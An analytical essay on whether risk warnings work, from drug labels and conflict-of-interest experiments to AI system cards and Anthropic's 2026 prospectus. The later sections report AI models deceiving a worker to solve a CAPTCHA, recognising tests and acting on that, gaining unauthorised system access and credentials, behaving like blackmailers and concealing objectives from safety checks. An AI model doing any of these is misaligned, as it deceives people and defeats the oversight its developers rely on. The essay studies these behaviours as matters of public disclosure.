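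Jiang and colleagues, also cited in *Whose Risks Count?*, found that share prices fall less after an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. This result is consistent with at least two explanations. Investors may have taken the danger into account when they bought the shares, in which case the risk had already lowered the share price. Or a familiar warning may make the incident seem less alarming, which would weaken the pressure on managers to fix the problem.

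### Drug labels and standard terms

Patients and shoppers face texts as crowded as those investors face, usually without analysts to read for them. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling*, Duke, Friedlin and Ryan (2011) used software to extract the side effects from more than 5,600 US drug labels. The average label listed about 70, commonly prescribed drugs averaged around 100, and one label listed 525. These counts give some support to the over-warning argument that drug makers use in court, but they don't show whether the minor side effects led doctors to overlook a serious one. Widely used drugs may also have longer lists because more patients have taken them and reported problems.

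Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, directly measured how often shoppers read software licences by tracking 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those left before they could have read more than a small part of it. Courts generally enforce such terms, even if unread, when the customer had a fair chance to read them.

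The study covered ordinary purchases, in which shoppers had little reason to expect an unpleasant surprise. People may read a warning about injury more carefully, especially if they see it on the product when they use it.

### When publishing a danger reduced it

Some disclosure rules seem to make firms safer. Since 2010, US law has required mine owners that file reports with the SEC to include their safety records in those reports. The records were already on a government website, so the law changed only where investors would see them. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners do not file with the SEC. Injuries and safety citations at the mines covered by the law fell by more than a tenth relative to the other mines, while productivity fell by about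 1%. The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a fall over time alone.

Mine owners had to publish counts of injuries and violations that anyone could compare across firms, whereas most risk factors describe things that might happen. Publishing a bad record also did not protect the owner from lawsuits. The result therefore shows what disclosure can do when it puts more pressure on a firm, but it does not predict the effect of a warning that relieves the firm of liability.

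The best-known example of such a rule is the Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures. On the day the first figures came out in 1989, the companies that appeared in them lost an average of $4.1 million in share value, according to Hamilton (1995) in *Pollution as News*. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose share value fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. By the end of the 1990s, total reported releases had fallen by nearly half.

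Researchers disagree about how much of that decline the inventory caused. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, so many factories would have had to cut emissions even without the inventory. The factories also estimated their own figures. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors. Factories reported large reductions in lead and nitric acid, but the monitors did not record declines as large. Some firms may have reported bigger cuts than they made.

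Inspectors assign restaurant hygiene grades, so the grades don't rely on self-reporting. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display an A, B or C in the window. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose by about 5%, that customers favoured restaurants with better grades, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. The study became a standard example of effective disclosure.

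Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the Los Angeles restaurant grades with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* and found no support for the claim that they had reduced illness. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began, so hospital admissions in Los Angeles would have fallen anyway as it faded. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent benefit. Hygiene scores in Los Angeles did rise, and kitchens may have become cleaner, but inspectors may also mark more generously when they know that one point separates an A from a B.

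## Experiments on how disclosure changes behaviour

In field studies, such as those of restaurant grades, researchers can mistake other changes for effects of disclosure. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who has to disclose. Most of the relevant experiments concern conflicts of interest, in which an adviser profits if the client makes a poor choice. For example, a doctor may own part of the clinic to which she refers a patient. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on such conflicts relies on disclosure. Disclosure warns the client, but it can also change how the adviser behaves.

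### Advice about a jar of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes their main experiment in full. For six rounds, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University acted as advisers or clients. The advisers knew that every jar of coins held between $10 and $30. In each round they examined a jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. Each client read one adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed its value. Clients earned up to $5 for an accurate guess and nothing if they were more than $5 off.

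Some advisers earned more when the client guessed accurately. The rest had a conflict of interest, because they earned more when the client guessed too high. For about half of these advisers, the client could read about the incentive in large bold type below the suggestion. All the advisers also recorded a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate, so the researchers could see how far each one exaggerated.

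| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated by $3.32 on average when their conflict was hidden and by $7.10 when it was disclosed. Clients who saw the disclosure trusted the suggestion less, and the gap between suggestion and guess widened by about $2.50, though this change was not statistically significant. The suggestions had risen by about $4, so the correction was too small. Clients' errors grew by 30% and their earnings fell by about a fifth, though the fall in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

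Cain acknowledges a flaw in the experiment. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, but even unbiased advisers undervalued them, so inflated advice sometimes moved clients closer to the truth. Clients whose advisers had a hidden conflict did no worse than clients with unbiased advisers. Clients who saw the disclosure were almost exactly right on average, but only because their large errors in both directions cancelled out. When the researchers instead measured errors against unbiased advisers' estimates, disclosure still did harm, raising the average error from $4.52 when the conflict was hidden to $6.20 when it was disclosed.

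In a second experiment, with 261 participants, clients had a more familiar task, estimating the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses from a photograph, a map and basic facts such as floor area. The advisers also knew the houses' tax valuations and what similar homes had sold for. Each client kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers who had to disclose a conflict wrote out the disclosure by hand.

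Conflicted advisers exaggerated house values by about $31,000 when they did not disclose the conflict and $52,000 when they did. This time the clients' extra discounting was statistically significant and moved them closer to the right answer, but they still did not discount enough. Clients earned 87 cents per house with disclosure and $1.37 without it. Disclosure made no difference when the adviser had no conflict, so disclosing did not by itself distort advice.

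Cain and Moore also tested whether the wording of a warning matters. They asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students learned that the source wanted to push their answers in a particular direction. Others got a vague warning, modelled on industry boilerplate, that the source might have been trying to influence them. The suggested answers swayed the students, and the type of warning made no significant difference. The experiment doesn't support the idea, which judges apply to securities filings, that a specific warning helps readers more than a generic one. It also can't show that warnings are useless, because every student received one and the groups were small.

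### Following advice that one distrusts

A client who distrusts an adviser may still find it awkward to say no. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) asked people in Pittsburgh to choose which of two sets of prizes to roll a die for. In a pilot test, 98% preferred set A. A conflicted adviser watched the client decide, and won a prize only if the client chose set B.

When the adviser disclosed the conflict of interest, 76% of clients chose the worse set, B, compared with 42% when the adviser did not mention it. Among clients whose adviser had recommended B, those who received a disclosure trusted the advice less but felt more uncomfortable rejecting it. Sah and colleagues call this a "panhandler effect", because "I gain if you choose B" can sound like a request for a favour. The difference was larger with more valuable prizes, at 75% with disclosure and 30% without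 it.

In further experiments, the pressure was weaker when a third party disclosed the conflict instead of the adviser. 53% of clients then chose the worse set, compared with 75% when the adviser disclosed it. Even fewer did so if they believed the adviser did not know they had been told about the conflict. Privacy also weakened the pressure. When clients chose in front of an adviser who had disclosed a conflict, 71% picked the worse set, but this fell to 41% once the adviser had left and they could change their minds.

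This pressure probably matters little for a product label or a share prospectus, since the reader can decide without facing anyone. However, privacy did not remove it completely. Among clients who made their only choice in private, 42% took the worse prizes after a disclosure, compared with 12% without one. Those clients had still met the adviser, who would later find out what they had chosen.

Advisers who disclosed in these experiments did not give significantly worse advice than those who did not. In the first, 88% of those who disclosed recommended the worse prizes, compared with 77% of those who did not. In the experiment on private choices, the figures were 64% with disclosure and 76% without. Advisers could only recommend one set or the other, and most recommended the worse one even without disclosing, so they had less room to exaggerate than the advisers with the coin jars.

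### Why disclosure might make advisers worse

Cain's dissertation offers two main explanations for the exaggeration. One is strategic and does not involve the adviser's conscience. An adviser who wants a client to guess $25, and expects the client to subtract $3 from any suggestion, will suggest $28. If disclosure leads the adviser to expect a $6 discount, the adviser will suggest $31.

The other explanation is moral licensing, in which people feel entitled to act worse after acting well. An adviser who has disclosed a conflict may feel less guilty about exploiting it. The adviser may also think that the audience has been warned and must now look after itself. Comment j gave manufacturers a legal basis for a similar belief. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations and described each as a way disclosure can make advice more biased.

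The prize experiments hint at licensing. If the client chose the worse set of prizes, the adviser could privately pick either set as a reward. In the first experiment, 62% of advisers who had disclosed their conflict of interest took the better prizes, compared with 33% of those who had hidden it. Sah and colleagues suggest that advisers who hid the conflict were trying to believe their own advice, while those who disclosed it felt no need to. But the comparison involved only 50 advisers, and the difference was not statistically significant in the next experiment.

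The evidence for moral licensing has weakened as psychologists have repeated the original studies. Benoît Monin and Dale Miller introduced the idea in 2001, when they found that people who had first chosen a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) combined the existing studies and estimated an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which is fairly small. Published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals may have favoured positive results. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* corrected for this in two ways. One correction reduced the estimate to 0.18 and the other left no effect.

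In *Moral Licensing* (2024), Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, including Don Moore, who had worked on the coin-jar study, repeated a random selection of the experiments with samples two and a half times as large. Of the 25 findings they tested, 73% had originally shown licensing. Only 8% did so the second time (two findings, one of them marginal). Another 20% showed the opposite, with good behaviour leading to more good behaviour, and 72% showed no clear effect. Other large studies have also failed to find licensing. The entry *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* in FORRT's database of replications records an unsuccessful attempt with 940 participants. Giurge reports two experiments, each with more than 2,000 people, in which endorsing a woman for president did not make Democrats more willing to favour men for a job.

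One possible reason is that Donnelly and colleagues ran all their replications online, where nobody was watching. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025) compared 115 experiments and, after correcting for publication bias, found an effect of 0.51 standard deviations when other people could observe the participants and none when they could not. People may behave worse after a good deed because it has protected their reputation rather than eased their conscience. However, the experiments differed in many other ways, so observation may not explain the difference in results.

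The failed replications weaken moral licensing as an explanation for the coin-jar result more than they weaken the result itself. Most of them tested whether good deeds, such as buying a green product or recalling a kind act, led to bad ones. They did not test the effect of disclosing a conflict, and strategic exaggeration could produce the same bad advice without licensing.

### Advisers who could avoid the conflict

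In the coin-jar experiment, advisers could not change how the researchers paid them. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested what happens when advisers can. Their advisers knew how many dots were filled in on a large grid, while clients saw only a small corner of it and had to estimate the total. Clients earned $5 if they came within ten dots.

The first experiment again gave the advisers no choice. They earned $5 if the client guessed too high and $10 if the client was at least 100 dots too high. Their suggestions averaged 29 dots too high when the conflict was hidden and 92 too high when they had to disclose it. Clients who saw the disclosure guessed 100 dots too high on average, so as a group they did not correct for the bias. This reproduced the coin-jar result with members of the public, although Loewenstein worked on both studies.

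In the second experiment, advisers could choose to earn $5 for an accurate guess or accept a conflict of interest and earn $10 for a guess at least 100 dots too high. The share who accepted the conflict fell from 63% when they could keep the choice secret to 33% when they had to disclose it. The average suggestion fell from 62 dots too high to eight, and the share of clients who guessed accurately rose from 14% to 35%. Most advisers who turned the conflict down gave an ethical reason, and they earned less on average than those who accepted it.

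A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added a group who could choose whether to disclose. The researchers told clients when an adviser in this group had not disclosed. The share of advisers who accepted the conflict of interest was 39% without disclosure, 23% when disclosure was voluntary and 16% when it was compulsory. Voluntary disclosure may work less well outside the laboratory, where nobody points out what a firm has omitted.

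These results suggest that disclosure does most good when the person disclosing can remove the problem. Having to disclose a conflict of interest gave advisers a reason to avoid it, but those who couldn't avoid one could only decide how far to exploit it. A saw maker that can add a guard is like the advisers who could avoid a conflict, and a drug maker that cannot remove a side effect is closer to those who couldn't. Mine injuries and reported toxic releases also fell after the disclosure of things that firms could partly control.

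Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a version of the coin-jar task in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are more sceptical of encouraging laboratory results, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Doctors and other professionals are often biased without realising it, which makes the bias harder for a client to judge.

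### Whether a warning reduces blame

When something goes wrong, an earlier warning can also affect how people judge the person who gave it. Accounting researchers have tested this because US regulators proposed that auditors identify "critical audit matters", the parts of a company's accounts that were especially difficult to check. Auditors feared that these disclosures would expose them to more lawsuits.

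Kachelmeier, Rimkus and colleagues ran experiments with MBA students, financial analysts and attorneys for *The Forewarning Effect of Critical Audit Matter Disclosures Involving Measurement Uncertainty* (2020). Participants who read a critical audit matter disclosure about measurement uncertainty had less confidence in the accounts even before they learned of an error. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *New 'Critical Audit Matters' Serve as Warning for Investors* (2016), the research suggests that the disclosure could reduce auditors' legal risk by acting as an implied disclaimer of responsibility.

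Posner (2016) reports that class-action attorneys who sue auditors were harder to persuade. They seemed to hold auditors responsible for serious errors whatever the report had disclosed. When questioned further, even they accepted that a disclosure about the relevant part of the accounts could strengthen the auditor's legal position. The study concerned uncertain valuations, and the researchers cautioned that the result might not apply to matters that are plainly right or wrong in hindsight.

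Another experiment, *The Importance of Clarification of Auditors' Responsibilities*, found the opposite. People acting as jurors judged an auditor more negligent when the audit report had flagged the matter in dispute, unless the report also explained how much assurance an audit provides. The two results fit different readings of a warning, since a reader may conclude that the auditor was honest about the uncertainty or that the auditor knew where to look and still missed the error. Product warnings can be read in the same two ways in court.

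Neither result transfers easily to manufacturers, because a manufacturer creates the danger it warns about, while an auditor checks accounts somebody else prepared. People may be less forgiving of a firm that could have removed the danger.

### From advisers to companies and regulators

In these experiments, each adviser wrote the advice, knew about the warning and kept the money. A company divides those roles, so its lawyers may write the risk factors while its engineers decide how safe the product should be, and the engineers may never read what the lawyers wrote. The warning could then have no effect on the engineers' consciences, or it could convince them that another department had dealt with the problem.

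Cain's dissertation considers whether groups behave better than individuals. In earlier bargaining experiments, groups cooperated less with one another than individuals did and made less generous offers. These results suggest a group of advisers might exploit a disclosure at least as readily as one adviser would. But Cain notes that groups do not exaggerate every bias, and calls the evidence plausible but not indisputable.

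A few experiments come closer to working life. Griffin (2014) and Asbahr and Ruhnke (2019) found signs that auditors give way to a client's managers more readily over a disputed figure when the audit report will contain expanded disclosures, though other research on auditors reached a different conclusion. According to Nautilus' *Why Doing Good Makes It Easier to Be Bad*, the economist John List and a colleague concluded that an employer's donation to charity led workers to misbehave in ways that hurt the firm. That experiment tested licensing inside an organisation, but the good deed was a donation rather than a disclosure.

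Strategic exaggeration might carry over to companies more easily, because it does not depend on feelings of guilt. A firm that expects a warning to put off customers could advertise more boldly to win them back. Smokers alleged something similar about cigarette makers, whose advertising they said had played down the official warning.

None of these experiments included a regulator. Cain expects disclosure to work better for experienced people who see many similar cases, such as institutional investors and managers in government agencies, than for patients or home buyers. Regulators might therefore discount a company's claims more accurately than the students did. They might also scrutinize a company less once it has published its risks, but an experiment on clients guessing prices cannot test this.

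The experiments did not test warnings about AI either. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes gives users less information than the coin-jar clients had. Those clients knew that the advice was probably too high and still corrected too little, while a chatbot's user does not know which answers are wrong or in what direction. But a chatbot has no sales commission to motivate exaggeration, so the harm in the coin-jar experiment may not arise in the same way.

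To test whether a liability shield makes firms less careful, an experiment would have to let people choose between fixing a danger and warning about it, with the warning sometimes ending their liability. Sah and Loewenstein came closest, because their advisers could remove a conflict of interest instead of disclosing it. But disclosure did not protect the advisers from any penalty, so they had less reason to prefer it to a fix than a firm that could defeat a lawsuit by giving a warning.

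## What AI developers disclose in system cards and share prospectuses

AI developers describe the risks of their models mainly in system cards and risk reports, which are for the public, and in share prospectuses, which are for investors. The same danger often appears in both kinds of document, but the wording differs, and so does the law that applies if a description is inaccurate.

### From model cards to risk reports

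*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, introduced the model card. It proposed that anyone who releases a machine-learning model should publish a page or two on its intended uses, the data behind it and how often it errs for different groups of people. A sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs let users check whether it worked as well on older men as on everyone else. The cards were meant to stop people from using a model for something it did badly.

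OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 (2023) ran to about 60 pages and covered a much wider range of dangers. The company asked more than 50 outside experts to provoke bad behaviour from the model, and it printed answers to harmful requests from an early version beside those from the released version. One outside group found that GPT-4 could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but during the test the model claimed to have poor eyesight to persuade a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it. In the technical report that came with the card, OpenAI withheld the model's size and training data, citing competition and safety.

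Anthropic later added a separate kind of document, the risk report. Anthropic (2025) described its first one as practice for obligations it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for when a more capable model needs stronger safeguards. It reported a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic also published an outside assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, titled *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

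Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which had grown to 186 pages by August 2026, sets out the company's case on misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend) as eight numbered claims. One claim, supported by four narrower ones, is that severe, pervasive and so far undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". The report then lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. This format makes the reasoning easier to challenge than an ordinary list of risks, because a critic who rejects one claim can see which conclusion depended on it.

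Anthropic also used the report to raise its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is. It made a similar change to its risk estimate for help with known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), credited the company with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. His favourable verdict assumed that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst, which most readers cannot check.

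### Tying a risk to a decision

A risk statement is more useful when it commits the developer to doing something. Some statements in Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 do this, and others don't. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2, which it announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted organisations and individuals get direct access to Mythos.

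Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical knowledge make a known weapon. It crosses CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with "some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2.

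| Risk | Anthropic's assessment in the card's summary | Decision attached to it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Past CB-1, short of CB-2 | Give Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 |
| Cyberattacks | Strongest capabilities of any model the company had released | Set Fable's filters with a wider safety margin, even if they block some harmless uses |
| Automated AI research | Risk low, with acceleration "in line with current trends" | None in that passage |
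| Misalignment | Risk low, previously very low | None in that passage |

Anthropic attributed the higher misalignment rating to recent incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Readers can infer something about the company's confidence from the change, but not what rating would have delayed the release.

Other developers had also begun to organise their cards around thresholds. In its GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for "High" capability, but that it had applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution. Google reported in its 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had set off an early alert for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level, and that the company had sped up its work on safeguards in response. OpenAI's statement was the strongest commitment,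 because the company acted before it had proof.

A developer can copy "our models may cause harm" from one year's document to the next, but a threshold requires it to decide whether each new model crosses it. The developer also sets the threshold, which weakens this check. Anthropic's August report included revised thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons alongside its findings on those risks. Developers may have good reasons to revise thresholds as tests improve, but a drug maker cannot rewrite the FDA's standard in the document that reports its trial results.

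Developers can disclose precisely how often a problem occurs without showing how much it matters. In November Anthropic reported signs of "evaluation awareness" in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2. In those transcripts, tools for reading the model's internal states indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

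When a model acts on a suspicion that it is being tested, an audit can understate how often it would behave harmfully in real use. Suppose auditors find harmful conduct in 2% of transcripts, all of it among the 57% in which the model was not acting on such a suspicion. The rate in that group is 3.5%, which would be the better guide to real use. An audit could also overstate the rate, because a model that thinks nothing is real might behave worse than it would with actual customers.

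The industry as a whole has not become more open, even though its documents have grown longer. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that began at Stanford, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models and what happens after release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the fall may be due to new questions and newly scored companies, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models in use. A high score does not mean that the published information is accurate.

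### The August report and METR's review

In its public August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also shared a private version with METR, which gave METR an unusual chance to compare a public risk report with what the company knew. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

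Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's main indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not plainly false, but it omitted how close the estimate was to two and how easily the true figure could be higher. The passage gave the wrong impression even though it was far more specific than most risk factors.

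In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had made a related objection to the previous report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), arguing that Anthropic's reasoning missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

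METR published a second document the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This was the finding that the general press covered, in articles such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

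In its main analysis, METR found that a score combining many benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. As Brinsa recounts, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how difficult the benchmark tasks were assumed to be. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

The October finding also doesn't prove that the August sentence was wrong. Anthropic had written about how much AI was speeding up its research, while METR measured a speed-up from all causes, three months after the period the report covered. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase, so if progress had doubled, AI alone would have sped it up by a factor of about 1.8. The wording of Anthropic's private report is stronger evidence that the company understated the acceleration.

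The September system card has a similar problem. Anthropic reassured readers that Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up research was "in line with current trends", and that METR's testing was consistent with its assessment. Being in line with the trend was not very reassuring if the trend itself had become much steeper. Mowshowitz was blunter about the equivalent part of the next card, which he discussed under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

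Readers cannot settle the matter themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers' work, and OpenAI had given a similar reason for withholding information about GPT-4. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

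*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier assessment for METR, appeared without redactions, although Anthropic could have vetoed it. It drew only on the company's internal report, whereas METR's later, more searching review relied on evidence that METR could not publish.

### Anthropic's prospectus

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed an S-1 and planned to list its shares on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT. The filing's risk factors fill about 94 of its roughly 300 pages, by Nolan's count. They would take almost five hours to read at 240 words a minute. The quantum computing firm Quantinuum had the second-longest risk factors section in Mills's comparison of technology filings, at 50,400 words.

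No agency certifies the accuracy of these disclosures. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus" and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Anthropic therefore has no equivalent of the approved label that protected Monsanto. It also cannot use the statutory safe harbor for forecasts, which excludes initial public offerings.

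The risk factors contain at least three kinds of passage, which give investors different information.

| Kind of passage | Examples from the filing |
|---|---|
| Generic risks | Competition, regulation or the economy could hurt the business. AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". |
| Specific risks | Anthropic's models write much of its code and perform some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. The company's ability to measure alignment "may decline". It must make minimum payments for some computing power whatever the demand. |
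| Events that have already happened | Four models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. AI models, including Anthropic's own, behaved in ways resembling blackmail. The company underestimated how much computing power it would need. The Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. |

The warning about humanity is extraordinary for a prospectus, but it belongs in the first row because it would fit any company that builds the most advanced models. An investor cannot use it to tell Anthropic from its rivals. Anthropic also warned that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and perhaps of the whole insurance industry. This matters to victims as well as shareholders, because valid claims might go unpaid if the losses also exceeded the company's own funds.

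Anthropic's account of past events is the most concrete part of its disclosure. During cybersecurity evaluations, one model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access to a real system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed an individual's personal information. Shareholders had accused Alphabet and Facebook of describing known problems as mere possibilities. Anthropic avoided that mistake by reporting the incident as something that had happened. It also said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. That is also a statement about the past, and investors could challenge it if it proved wrong.

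The passage on measuring alignment is harder to classify because it combines a stated fact with a possible consequence. Anthropic stated as fact that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, but said only that this "may" affect its own measurements. A shareholder could later argue that the measurements had already started to become less reliable, and might cite the rising share of audits in which models act on a suspicion of being tested. The company could answer that a model's awareness of a test does not show that the test has stopped working.

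Anthropic also told investors that its models' capabilities might "advance more rapidly" than its ability to develop and check safety measures. This warning is more significant because a long delay for safety reasons could be expensive. The company's success depends on having the best models, and some of its computing contracts require payment even if sales slow.

Anthropic's first amendment, filed on November 2, added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The amendment listed $895.4 billion in commitments for computing power. Mills had reported $750 billion from the October version, though the two figures may not cover the same contracts.

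### Too alarming or not alarming enough

Mills called these the wildest risk factors in the history of public offerings. Mowshowitz, by contrast, wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. He also noted that Anthropic's core business plan was to have AI improve the next generation of AI, and that the company expected to lose to rivals if this failed. He dismissed much of the rest as repetitive boilerplate.

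The two readings are compatible because Mills compared the filing with other companies' prospectuses, while Mowshowitz compared it with what Anthropic and its staff had said elsewhere. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the decade, according to The State of AI. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

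Before Anthropic's prospectus appeared, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the lawyers would handle existential risk. In the prospectus, Anthropic acknowledged that concern about this risk exists even "within our organization", which conveys much less than its leaders' own estimates of the chance of extinction. Those estimates are personal opinions, and lawyers have good reason to keep them out of a document that can make the company liable for honest mistakes. But an investor who read only the prospectus could miss how seriously the company's leaders take the danger.

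Anthropic also listed its own candour as a risk, warning investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti pointed out. It warned separately that its safety positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The second warning followed a dispute with the Pentagon, which made its supply-chain designation after Anthropic refused to allow uses that included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

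These passages count against the view that Anthropic sees disclosure purely as protection. But they are weak evidence of what Anthropic expects, because companies have little reason to omit any risk. A document can also protect the company while serving another purpose. A warning about rogue models makes it harder for a shareholder to claim surprise, but an injured bystander could quote the same warning as evidence.

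Chakravorti objects that the prospectus covers harm to other people only where it might become a cost to Anthropic. He and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who bore the harm. He reports that the filing mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, the loss of skill in people who rely on AI. He proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement". In it, the company would state who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

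Chakravorti has a legal basis for this argument. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware law requires such a company to report periodically on how it has served those people, and Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results.

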